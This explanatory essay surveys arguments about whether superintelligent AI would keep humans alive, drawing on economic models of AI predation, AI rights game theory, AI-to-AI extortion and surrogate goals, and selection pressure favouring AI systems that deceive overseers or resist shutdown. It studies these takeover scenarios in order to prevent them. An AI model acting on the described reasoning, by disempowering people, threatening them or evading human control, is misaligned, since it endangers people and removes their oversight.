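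In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. He calculates that leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose the AI about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy, less than one part in a billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give even though he could easily afford it.

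The comparison is a good reply to the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so takes few resources, since an indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a small amount. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who expects AI to have some concern for people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people's survival would leave the gap, which takes less than half that amount.

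Sparing people would take a very small share of an AI's resources only after it had spread through the solar system. While its factories were still on Earth, preserving farmland and breathable air could tie up much of what it wanted to use. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore remove them long before it had spread that far, unless it was patient enough to treat an early delay as small compared with everything it expected to gain later.

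Nate Soares, who wrote the mathematical paper on convergent goals with Benson-Tilsen, gives another reason an AI might kill people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing people would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they built next. An AI that cared slightly about people might do something less drastic, such as taking away advanced computers and the factories that make them, which would leave people alive but with much less say in their own affairs.

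Soares also questions the comparison with animals. He writes that one reason people have not taken cows apart for their materials is that nobody yet knows how to turn those materials into something more useful than a cow. A more capable AI might know how to do that with people. The horse population also fell dramatically when cars replaced horses. Christiano replies that people kill cows to achieve something that matters to them, but would not do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. Farm animals are an awkward example for both men because many are kept alive only to be used as food, which is exploitative.

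Even an AI that really cared about people could act on that concern in ways they would not choose. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that cares about people getting what they want might grant every wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might first separate people so that they cannot kill one another and then grant their wishes, and all but the most careful people would ruin their minds or their lives by what they wished for.

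Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but he objects to predicting extinction from the assumption that AI systems will not care at all. Soares does not claim to be highly confident that people will get no future, and allows that they might be left a small one somewhere. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce concern for people, and how likely that concern is to resemble what people mean by the word. No experiment has settled either question. In a reply on the same LessWrong page, one contributor says that very slight concern is especially likely to wear away while AI systems compete with one another, before they learn to coordinate.

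If keeping people alive takes very few resources, c in the formula is close to zero, and whether people survive depends almost entirely on whether the sum of the b's is positive or negative, however small it is. If one AI would give up a billionth of all resources to keep people alive and another would give up two billionths to be rid of them, the second gets its way. Christiano sets such hostility aside in his argument. It may be rarer than concern, since language models learn from human writing and few writers want humanity gone. But if training can accidentally leave an AI with slight concern for people, it could also leave one with slight hostility, and both are more likely to turn up when many AI systems take part in the agreement.

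## What people can offer, and threats against them

An indifferent AI may still keep people alive as long as their work, goods or property are worth more to it than the land and energy they use. This kind of safety does not require any AI to care about people, so it could last even if alignment failed completely.

### Four cases for an indifferent AI

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies economists' theories of rulers and bandits to a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own and produce. Thompson works through four cases, each leaving people with less protection than the one before.

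In the easiest case for people, governments can still punish the AI. The AI can buy zinc, which is worth E to it, or steal zinc, which is worth more (S). If people punish a theft, they take the zinc back and the AI suffers a loss (−P), perhaps from a fine or a cut in its electricity. The AI prefers trade to punishment, but people will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it (C) than they lose from the theft (L). Suppose people would lose 30 units by cutting the AI's electricity. They would do it over a theft of 50, so the AI does not attempt one, but they would let a theft of 20 go unpunished, so the AI steals 20.

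In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. It cannot take anything from their areas, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the AI steals everything now, it gets S, people leave, and it gets only a small amount, s, each year afterwards. If it skims a moderate amount, T, people stay and it gets T every year. It skims if

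δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the AI's discount factor, the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. It never pays for zinc, because Thompson assumes that even s is worth more to it than trading.

Competition helps people by letting them leave one AI's area for another's. A rival might take less from them because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, so one cooperative AI could also improve conditions in neighbouring areas, where other AI systems would want to keep people from leaving. But people can't take farmland or mines with them, and the AI systems might collude. For example, the Zoneminds in *Reign of Steel* could add a clause on returning runaways to their treaty.

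If people cannot leave, or one AI is far stronger than the rest, Thompson expects it to tax them. The formula is the same as before, but the later loss now arises because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. The economist Mancur Olson called a secure ruler's stake in its subjects' output an "encompassing interest". Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could make them more likely to steal. A patient AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more.

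Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owning AI would provide food, health care and education if doing so increased output. This would still be exploitation, like the labour camps of the Zoneminds, and people would have no say in how they lived.

The model also leaves out the option of replacing people, which a real AI would have. With that option, patience gives the AI a reason to keep people only if nothing else could use their land more productively. Suppose the AI could seize the 100 units, remove people and spend 150 units on machines that produce 60 units a year from the same land, starting the next year. With the numbers above, it steals if δ is below about 0.67 and taxes people if δ is between 0.67 and 0.82. Above 0.82 it replaces them, because it is patient enough to wait for the machines to recover what it spent on them.

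Thompson's final case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, which could happen if many AI systems have a weak hold on the same people and none can count on keeping it. People can anticipate that the AI would steal everything and produce only enough to live on. The AI then gains more by ignoring them, which is worth I, than by stealing the little they have. It could also pay in advance for zinc that they will make later, which is worth E on delivery. The AI will do this if β, the present value of a unit delivered later, is at least I/E. If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, β must be at least 0.6. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's work on late precolonial west central Africa, where people traded on credit with bandits who could have robbed them.

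| Case | Best outcome for people | Condition | Effect of rival AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | It buys zinc | C < L | None needed |
| Several AI systems compete | It skims | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Helpful, as people can move |
| One AI has no rivals | It taxes | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | None, unless they collude to trap people |
| The AI has no long-term stake | It pays in advance | β ≥ I/E | Harmful if they are why its stake is short |

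Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The replacement example shows that a patient AI can be just as dangerous. Trading on credit has a similar gap, because it assumes that an AI that doesn't trade with people will either rob them or ignore them. An AI that wanted their land would not ignore them, and one that could force them to mine more zinc by hurting them would not need to trade for it.

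Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer, but it is hard to see what they could offer if the AI needs nothing they have.

### Comparative advantage without a living wage

An AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. Suppose that in an hour on one chip, an AI can produce 100 units of research or control robots to repair 20 servers. In an hour, a person can produce 1 unit of research or repair 2 servers.

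| | Research per hour | Repairs per hour | Research given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one chip | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The person has a comparative advantage in repairs because they give up less research per repair than the AI does. If the AI gives the person 2 units of research per repair, the person gets 4 units in an hour instead of producing 1, and the AI gives up 4 units for two repairs instead of 10. Any rate between 0.5 and 5 units per repair would leave both better off. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine which rate they agree on.

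It does not guarantee a living wage either. The AI will pay at most 10 units for an hour of human repairs. Suppose the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run a chip for 12 minutes, which would produce 20 units of research. If people had to buy that land and energy at the price the AI would pay, their wages would cover at most half the cost.

People would keep a comparative advantage if the AI improved, but they still could not earn enough to live on. If the AI becomes ten times better at research alone, the highest wage rises from 10 to 100, but the land and energy are then worth 200. If it becomes ten times better at repairs too, the highest wage stays at 10, and the land and energy are worth 200.

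Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that how an AI would treat people depends on which resource it is short of. Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of energy, it will prefer to maintain its own servers, because people would use more energy to do the same work. It would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark". If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people for any task that would otherwise take up chip time, because there are infinitely many primes and it could always use that time to look for more. In exchange, it can give people energy or vaccine formulas, which they need and it can easily provide.

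This could make people rich while the shortage of chips lasted. But an AI short of chips has a strong reason to build more chip factories, which need land and energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that human prosperity is not guaranteed, but they think people may remain better than AI systems at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, for longer than many expect. Trade in resources alone would protect people only until the AI had bought everything it wanted.

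According to *Comparative Advantage and AI*, the theorem of comparative advantage shows that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. It does not rule out that one of them could do even better by killing the other and taking its property. The post also rejects the claim that European colonists hardly traded with Native Americans. The colonists traded with them and also took most of their land.

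People who expect AI to take what it wants often say, "We don't trade with ants." Their reasoning is that people are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer, and people could simply take anything ants did have. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) calls this broadly wrong. One important difference is that AI systems can already talk to people, while people cannot make ants an offer. If they could, ants might do useful work in places too small for human hands.

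An AI that can talk with people can bargain with them, but it may not gain enough to make a bargain worthwhile. An AI about as capable as a large company would have good reasons to trade with useful human organisations, while one more capable than the whole of human civilisation might have no reason to.

*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. In the repair example, they would survive only if somebody gave them an income. People who owned land, power stations or shares in AI companies could live on the income from them, as long as AI systems respected their ownership.

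### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson compared this situation to retirement in a 2009 blog post that Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes. People choosing a country to retire in don't expect to sell their skills there, and mostly care whether its inhabitants are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson hopes that robots far more capable than people will deal with people under the same law that keeps the peace among the robots. In a very rich economy, even a small share of the wealth could then buy people a comfortable place, though not a central one.

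An indifferent AI might obey such a law because breaking it could endanger its own property. Suppose the AI owns 1,000 units and would get 10 more as its share of everything taken from people. If the seizure raised the chance of losing its own property by more than one percentage point, the AI would lose on average.

### Giving AI systems rights

People would have to give AI systems a reason to use human law. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives them a reason not to. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has a strong reason to delete or retrain it if it pursues goals of its own. If the AI resists, governments will side with the owner, so the AI has a reason to disable people permanently before they can act against it. Threatening it with punishment has little effect because it already expects deletion.

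One model describes a game between people and AI systems and treats each side as a single player. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| Before contract rights | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

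The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each.

A right not to be deleted would stop AI systems from rebelling only if exploiting them were profitable enough. In one version of the game, people who exploit AI systems without destroying them get 3,500 and leave the AI systems with 1,500. The AI systems then do better by obeying than by fighting back, which would get them 1,000. But if people could get at most 3,999 from a one-sided attack, they would keep less than 3,000 after giving the AI systems the more than 1,000 needed to prevent a rebellion. People would then do better by leaving the AI systems alone, which would expose people to attack. AI systems might also doubt that people would respect a right that costs people money, particularly if people expected the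 AI systems to become stronger.

Contracts can make both people and AI systems richer. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. People might give an AI system computing time in return for a vaccine. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach, but courts could enforce many small exchanges. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack.

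| With contract rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it still requires trust. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade gives each side a total of 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the total is 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

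The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. With their numbers, that holds only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. To reach 5,000, each must be worth at least 99.94 percent as much as the one before. With one exchange a day, this means valuing an exchange a year from now at about 80 percent of one today. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that trade has to be frequent or very valuable to compete with everything an attacker could seize.

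Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these examples, neither side could replace the other's work by copying itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems some rights that people have, such as the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private. Their argument is about AI systems that would run a real risk by fighting people, whereas a system that could safely overpower humanity might not need anything from people.

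### A law without people

Hanson's argument and the case for AI rights have the same weak point. AI systems could keep contracts and property rights among themselves but withdraw them from people. Courts in slave-owning societies similarly enforced contracts between owners while treating slaves as property.

The two-player game leaves out this possibility because it treats all AI systems as one side. Suppose that an AI gains 3 units a year from trading with people and 300 from trading with other AI systems. If it attacks people, it loses 303 units a year if the other systems stop trading with it in response, but only 3 if they don't. People's safety would then depend on whether the other AI systems would punish an attack on people by ending trade with the attacker.

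A cooperative AI would defend people's property, and even an indifferent one might do so out of concern for its own future. Every AI system can expect newer ones to overtake it, so a rule that the strong may take from the obsolete would threaten it too. However, people are easy to distinguish from AI systems, so the systems could agree on a rule that protects every AI, however outdated, but no people.

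Mixing people's property with that of AI systems would make such a rule harder to apply. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same power stations and lent each other money, taking everything from people would disrupt many contracts between AI systems. This would protect people more than owning a separate piece of land that AI systems could take without affecting one another. That protection would weaken if AI systems gradually bought people out.

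### Threats against people

If one AI cares about people, other AIs can use those people as hostages. Suppose an indifferent AI tells a cooperative one that it will poison a city unless it receives 20 units of computing power. The poisoning would take the indifferent AI 5 units, and the cooperative AI would count it as a loss of 50. With the side payments in the previous section, an AI asks for compensation for land it would otherwise have used, whereas here it demands computing power for not doing something it would otherwise have no reason to do.

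If every AI were indifferent to people, an AI could still threaten people to make them work, but it could not put pressure on another AI by threatening them. A cooperative AI would protect people, but its concern for them would also give rivals a reason to threaten them. The more it cared about them, the more a rival could demand. A rival might also threaten to do something worse than kill them, if the cooperative AI would give up more to prevent it.

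A threat works only if the protector believes it. Once the cooperative AI has refused its demand, the indifferent AI would lose 5 units and gain nothing by poisoning the city. It might still do so to build a reputation that makes its later threats more effective. It might also have already set up a weapon that fires automatically, or rewritten its own goals so that it always keeps its word. The ability to make binding commitments, which helps AI systems make peace, can therefore also help them threaten one another.

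The protector must also believe that payment will prevent the harm. An indifferent AI has nothing to gain by poisoning the city after receiving its 20 units, though it could return with another demand. A hostile AI is less likely to keep such a bargain. If it values the harm itself at 8 units, poisoning the city gains it a net 3 units, so it has a reason to attack whether or not anybody pays.

### A policy of refusing

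A protector can deter threats by refusing to give in. Suppose that the indifferent AI has to commit itself to the poisoning before it makes its demand, and that q is the chance that the cooperative AI will pay. The threat is worth making only if

20q > 5(1 − q)

or if q is above 0.2. If the cooperative AI can convince others that it will pay less than a fifth of the time, an indifferent AI gains nothing by threatening it. A slightly hostile AI that values the harm at 3 units needs less encouragement. Carrying out the threat costs it only 2 units on balance, so it will make the threat if q is above about 0.09. An AI hostile enough to gain from the poisoning itself will not be deterred at all.

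Refusing to give in to threats is dangerous if others make them anyway. Suppose a protector known to give in would receive one demand a year and lose 20 units each time. If it always refuses, it loses 50 units in any year in which a rival carries out a threat. Refusing is better on average only if that happens in fewer than 40 percent of years. Rivals could carry out threats more often if they don't believe the protector will refuse, or if they committed themselves before learning of its policy. If one AI is bound to refuse and the other is bound to carry out its threat, people suffer the harm and neither AI gains anything.

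The protector could also hide how much it cares about people. But this would make it harder for people, and for AI systems that might become its allies, to check that it was cooperative. If AI systems routinely inspected each other's goals, as some proposals for catching hostile systems require, they would also learn which of them would give up the most to protect people.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed another approach in 2017, meant to make threats less harmful when deterrence fails. It has since become part of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent large-scale suffering. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the approach with an example of two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the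 local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get what she wants, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the poisoning example, the cooperative AI could adopt the surrogate goal of preventing its rival from destroying 5 units of the rival's own computing power. It would have to respond to that threat exactly as it would to a threat to poison the city. If it gives in 70 percent of the time, the rival receives its 20 units as often as before. In the other 30 percent of cases, the rival destroys some of its own computing power and nobody dies.

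The rival loses nothing under this arrangement, so it has less reason to oppose it than to oppose a policy of refusing to give in. The protector also doesn't have to estimate in advance how likely a threat is or how much it would have to give up to prevent one. But it still loses resources whenever it gives in, so a surrogate goal does not stop extortion.

A surrogate goal also doesn't give the rival a reason to switch from threatening people to threatening the cooperative AI's computers. If both threats work equally well and take the same resources, the rival might still threaten the city. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an agent could be a little less willing to give in to threats against its original goal. The cooperative AI might give in 60 percent of the time when the rival threatens people and 70 percent when it threatens the AI's own computers. But a rival that didn't know about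 the surrogate goal, or didn't understand it, would go on threatening people, and the cooperative AI would refuse more often than it otherwise would have.

The rival also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. It knows that the cooperative AI's designers chose an event that harms nobody, so it may suspect that the AI will ignore the threat. Showing the rival the AI's code might help, if the rival can understand the code and trusts that it is genuine.

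Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models can adopt surrogate goals at all. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how the agents responded to the two. One method simply described the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another used further training to match the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat. A third divided the task into three steps:

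1. The model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the other side would otherwise have made.
3. The model responds to the rewritten version in a separate conversation, where nothing shows that the original threat was harmless.

Separating the steps matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information that nobody will get hurt. In a variation, the researchers also trained the model to rewrite threats. This training and one version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt.

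The researchers also checked for side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal should not prevent people from burning money when nobody is making a threat. Similarly, a cooperative AI should not spend resources stopping its neighbours from scrapping old computers when it could be helping people. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it leaves the response unchanged whenever the model detects no threat to burn money.

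These experiments tested only the agent that receives the threat, which could only give in or refuse. They do not show whether a rival would believe the surrogate goal was real and change its threats, which is what would protect people. A cooperative AI that could rewrite itself would also need a reason to keep caring about something harmless.

A hostile AI raises a further problem because it prefers threats that hurt people. If it values poisoning the city at 3 units, it loses 2 units on balance by carrying out that threat, but the full 5 by destroying its own computers. To make it switch, the protector would have to react just as strongly to a surrogate threat that the hostile AI could carry out while losing less than 2 units. Every other AI would then also lose less by carrying out a threat, which might encourage more threats.

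## How competition changes the mix of attitudes over time

Owners of AI systems would probably buy more computing power for the systems that earned the most, run more copies of them, and base the next generation on whatever had worked best. If concern for people makes a system even slightly less successful, cooperative systems will then make up a shrinking share of the population, even if no system changes its goals. Millidge counts this erosion of values among the risks of having several AI powers. Most stories about rival AI systems, including *Hyperion*, leave out this process and keep the factions fixed.

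### The ratio of cooperative to indifferent systems

Biologists use replicator equations to describe how a population changes when some types multiply faster than others. The simplest case has two types. Indifferent systems grow at a rate r per period and cooperative ones at r − c, where c is the growth they give up because they care about people. After t periods, the ratio of cooperative to indifferent systems is

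R(t) = R(0) × e^(−ct)

The shared growth rate r cancels out, so only the difference in growth rates, c, changes the ratio between the two groups. If cooperative systems outnumber indifferent ones nine to one at the start, the groups become equal in size after about 2.2/c periods, when e^(ct) reaches 9.

| Growth given up per period (c) | Periods until the groups are equal | Periods until 1 percent are cooperative |
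|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,200 | 6,800 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 680 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 68 |

A period could be one generation of a model. At c = 0.01, the groups would become equal after 110 years if a new generation appeared every six months, but after about four years if one appeared every week.

The number of cooperative systems can grow while their share shrinks. If r is 0.05 and c is 0.01, the cooperative systems multiply more than 6,000-fold before the indifferent systems catch up. People can remain safe beyond that point. In the earlier bargaining example, keeping people alive took 0.1 percent of all resources, and a cooperative AI would use up to half of its own resources for this. If all the other systems were indifferent, a cooperative AI with just over 0.2 percent of all resources could therefore keep people alive. At c = 0.01, the cooperative share would take about 840 periods to fall that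 low.

The direction reverses if people reward cooperative systems enough, for instance by preferring to buy from them. If the reward adds b to their growth rate, the ratio of cooperative systems to others changes as e^((b − c)t). With b = 0.03 and c = 0.01, cooperative systems grow faster than the others by 0.02 per period. If they began as one system in ten, they would make up half of all systems after about 110 periods.

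Hostility slows growth too, because a hostile system spends resources on harming people that it could use to expand. Over a long enough time, competition therefore tends to remove both hostility and concern, leaving indifference. People would benefit from this only if they survived the hostile systems first.

### Selection for weaker constraints

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Selection can work without genes as long as companies imitate a rival's successful design.

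In Hendrycks's account, competition leads to harm by weakening the constraints on AI agents, even if nobody wants this outcome. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will generally do better and other companies will copy it. Agents that mislead their overseers or are hard to switch off also tend to spread. For example, if an agent has become part of how a power grid runs, its owner will hesitate to replace it.

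Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, with or without intending to. He also uses the word for AI systems that are generous to each other but not to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and extends the word to AI systems that help build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control.

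Evolution has produced animals that help one another, but Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms behind this cooperation would not lead AI systems to help people. Returning favours makes sense only while people have favours to offer. A tendency to help relatives would lead AI systems to help other AI systems, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups that cooperate well outcompete others, but once people add nothing to a group, groups made up only of AI systems will do better.

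If AI systems can rewrite their own values, Hendrycks expects competition to end in "fitness convergence", where systems that value only their own spread displace all others.

Hendrycks writes that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, so only its intensity is uncertain. That intensity determines whether the change takes 22 periods or 2,200. He expects strong selection if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense economic or military competition, but he doesn't estimate how much caring about people would slow a system's growth. His main historical evidence is that developers moved from transparent programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. This shows that competition can erode safety features, but it is weaker evidence that competition erodes concern for people, because Deep Blue had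 no such concern.

### Competition among companies and states

People can also be harmed without any AI system becoming less caring, because competition changes the companies and governments that use AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about a "Production Web". In the first version, companies use AI to automate management. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated companies can negotiate faster with each other than with people, and eventually they can mine, build and manufacture without any human input. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to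 stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one person wanders off and it doesn't matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that market structure explains such failures better than the behaviour of particular firms does. Shutting down one dangerous company would therefore achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to produce and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

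Competition only partly explains the ending of Critch's story, because a company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as completely and still refuse to destroy the air they breathe. The companies' true objectives in the story are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices. The danger arises because competition rewards companies for handing over control before anyone knows what objectives their systems have. Even a company that served its shareholders faithfully might harm people who owned no shares.

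Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A state that taxes AI profits instead of its citizens' labour also has less reason to represent them. Organisations that keep people involved lose ground to those that don't.

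Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which allows them to replace more people. Workers and schools may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less useful even before the technology is ready. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this.

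They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot meet their basic needs, and classes it as an unintentional risk.

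Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that being needed gives people influence, but other things may too. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners can vote and most workers expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether that support would last if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position. The argument also depends on how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did a large part of the work, companies and states would still need them.

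### Harm from systems that work as specified

AI systems can also jointly harm people when each one does exactly what its specification requires. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI reservation services in San Francisco in 2027. Each makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Restaurants have empty tables despite being fully booked on paper, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

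Trivedi and colleagues blame what they call "solipsistic" AI development, in which developers train and test systems against a world that doesn't react to them. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems do react, and the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in their behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. Suppose a service would gain 10 units from phantom bookings if restaurants did nothing, but restaurants respond by overbooking and the service loses 15. It gains 10 units in testing but ends up 5 units worse off after release. It may still not stop, because a service that stopped alone would lose tables to the other two and still face overbooked restaurants.

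A society can settle into many patterns of this kind, some much worse than others, and a bad one may be hard to leave. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society chooses good patterns and avoids bad ones. An AI that is cooperative in the sense of caring about people could therefore still fail to cooperate in the sense Trivedi and colleagues use.

Their appendix gives a mathematical argument that stronger exploitation can make a system perform worse after release. It assumes that other parties' reactions harm the system, and shows that large enough reactions outweigh its direct gains. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. Their real examples, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating, involve systems far short of superintelligence. They are evidence that collective harm occurs, but not that greater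 intelligence would fail to prevent it.

### Preserving goals and reaching the limits of growth

An AI system that cares about people would have a reason to protect that concern from change, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued of goals in general. This answers part of Hendrycks's argument about fitness convergence, since a system has no reason to make spreading its highest goal just because other systems spread faster. But to keep its share of the population, it must also grow nearly as fast as its rivals.

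It could do so by using as few resources as possible on people at first and helping them more once it had expanded. If it postponed everything except keeping people alive, c might be very small. But people might have to live poorly for a long time, and they would have to trust that the help would come.

Growth cannot continue forever, which also limits how much selection can do. Suppose concern for people costs cooperative systems a fixed fraction f of the growth rate. By the time the indifferent systems have grown by a factor of G, the ratio is

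R = R(0) × G^(−f)

The table again starts at nine to one. It sets G at 20 trillion, roughly the Sun's total power output divided by the power the world uses today.

| Fraction of growth given up (f) | Final ratio of cooperative to indifferent | Final cooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 8.7 | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.42 | 30 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.000002 | 0.0002 percent |

If cooperative systems gave up only the 0.1 percent needed for people's survival in the bargaining example, they would lose almost nothing relative to the others. Caution could set them back far more than providing food and land. A system that waited for human approval at every step might easily grow half as fast as one that didn't, and would become a negligible part of the mix.

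Selection may also continue after growth ends. Systems could still buy out or conquer one another, and they would still have to replace worn-out machines. Selection would weaken only if each system could keep what it already had.

### Rewards from customers and the law

Buyers, courts and regulators can make concern for people profitable. Hendrycks himself gives the example of American commercial aviation, where regulators must approve aircraft before they enter service and deaths fell by 95 percent in two decades. Airlines still compete, but regulators prevent them from gaining an advantage by flying cheaper, unsafe aircraft.

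Concern for people is harder to check than an aircraft, and an indifferent AI can imitate it. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help a system spread. Suppose cooperative systems receive the reward b and bear the cost c, while imitators receive the reward without the cost. If people detect a fraction d of the imitators and deny them the reward, cooperative systems grow faster only when

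b × d > c

With b = 0.03 and c = 0.01, people would have to catch more than a third of the imitators. If the imitators improved until people caught only a fifth of them, the reward b would have to rise above 0.05.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions. They are responding to the view that it will do so by itself, because users and regulators will reject systems that don't cooperate. The parties must meet repeatedly and recognise one another, bad conduct must damage a reputation or bring punishment, and selection must work before the harm has built up. They argue that AI often doesn't meet these conditions, since developers can retrain a system or release it through a shell company that hides who is responsible. They mention an experiment in which language models did learn to cooperate under competition between groups, but those models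 played a repeated game with known partners and fixed rules.

Law also has to apply in enough countries. In one version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs too or become less important. To remove this competitive pressure, Hendrycks calls for unprecedented cooperation among companies and nations. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. The property and contract rights Salib and Goldstein propose would weaken that influence.

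### When a mixed population lasts

A mix of cooperative and indifferent AI systems is temporary if one type always grows faster. The mix can last if which type grows faster depends on their current shares, or if neither type can increase its share.

| Growth advantage of cooperative systems | What happens to the mix |
|---|---|
| Always negative | Indifferent systems take over |
| Always positive | Cooperative systems take over |
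| Falls from positive to negative as they become common | It settles at a stable balance |
| Rises from negative to positive as they become common | One type takes over, depending on the starting point |
| Zero | It stays as it is until something disturbs it |

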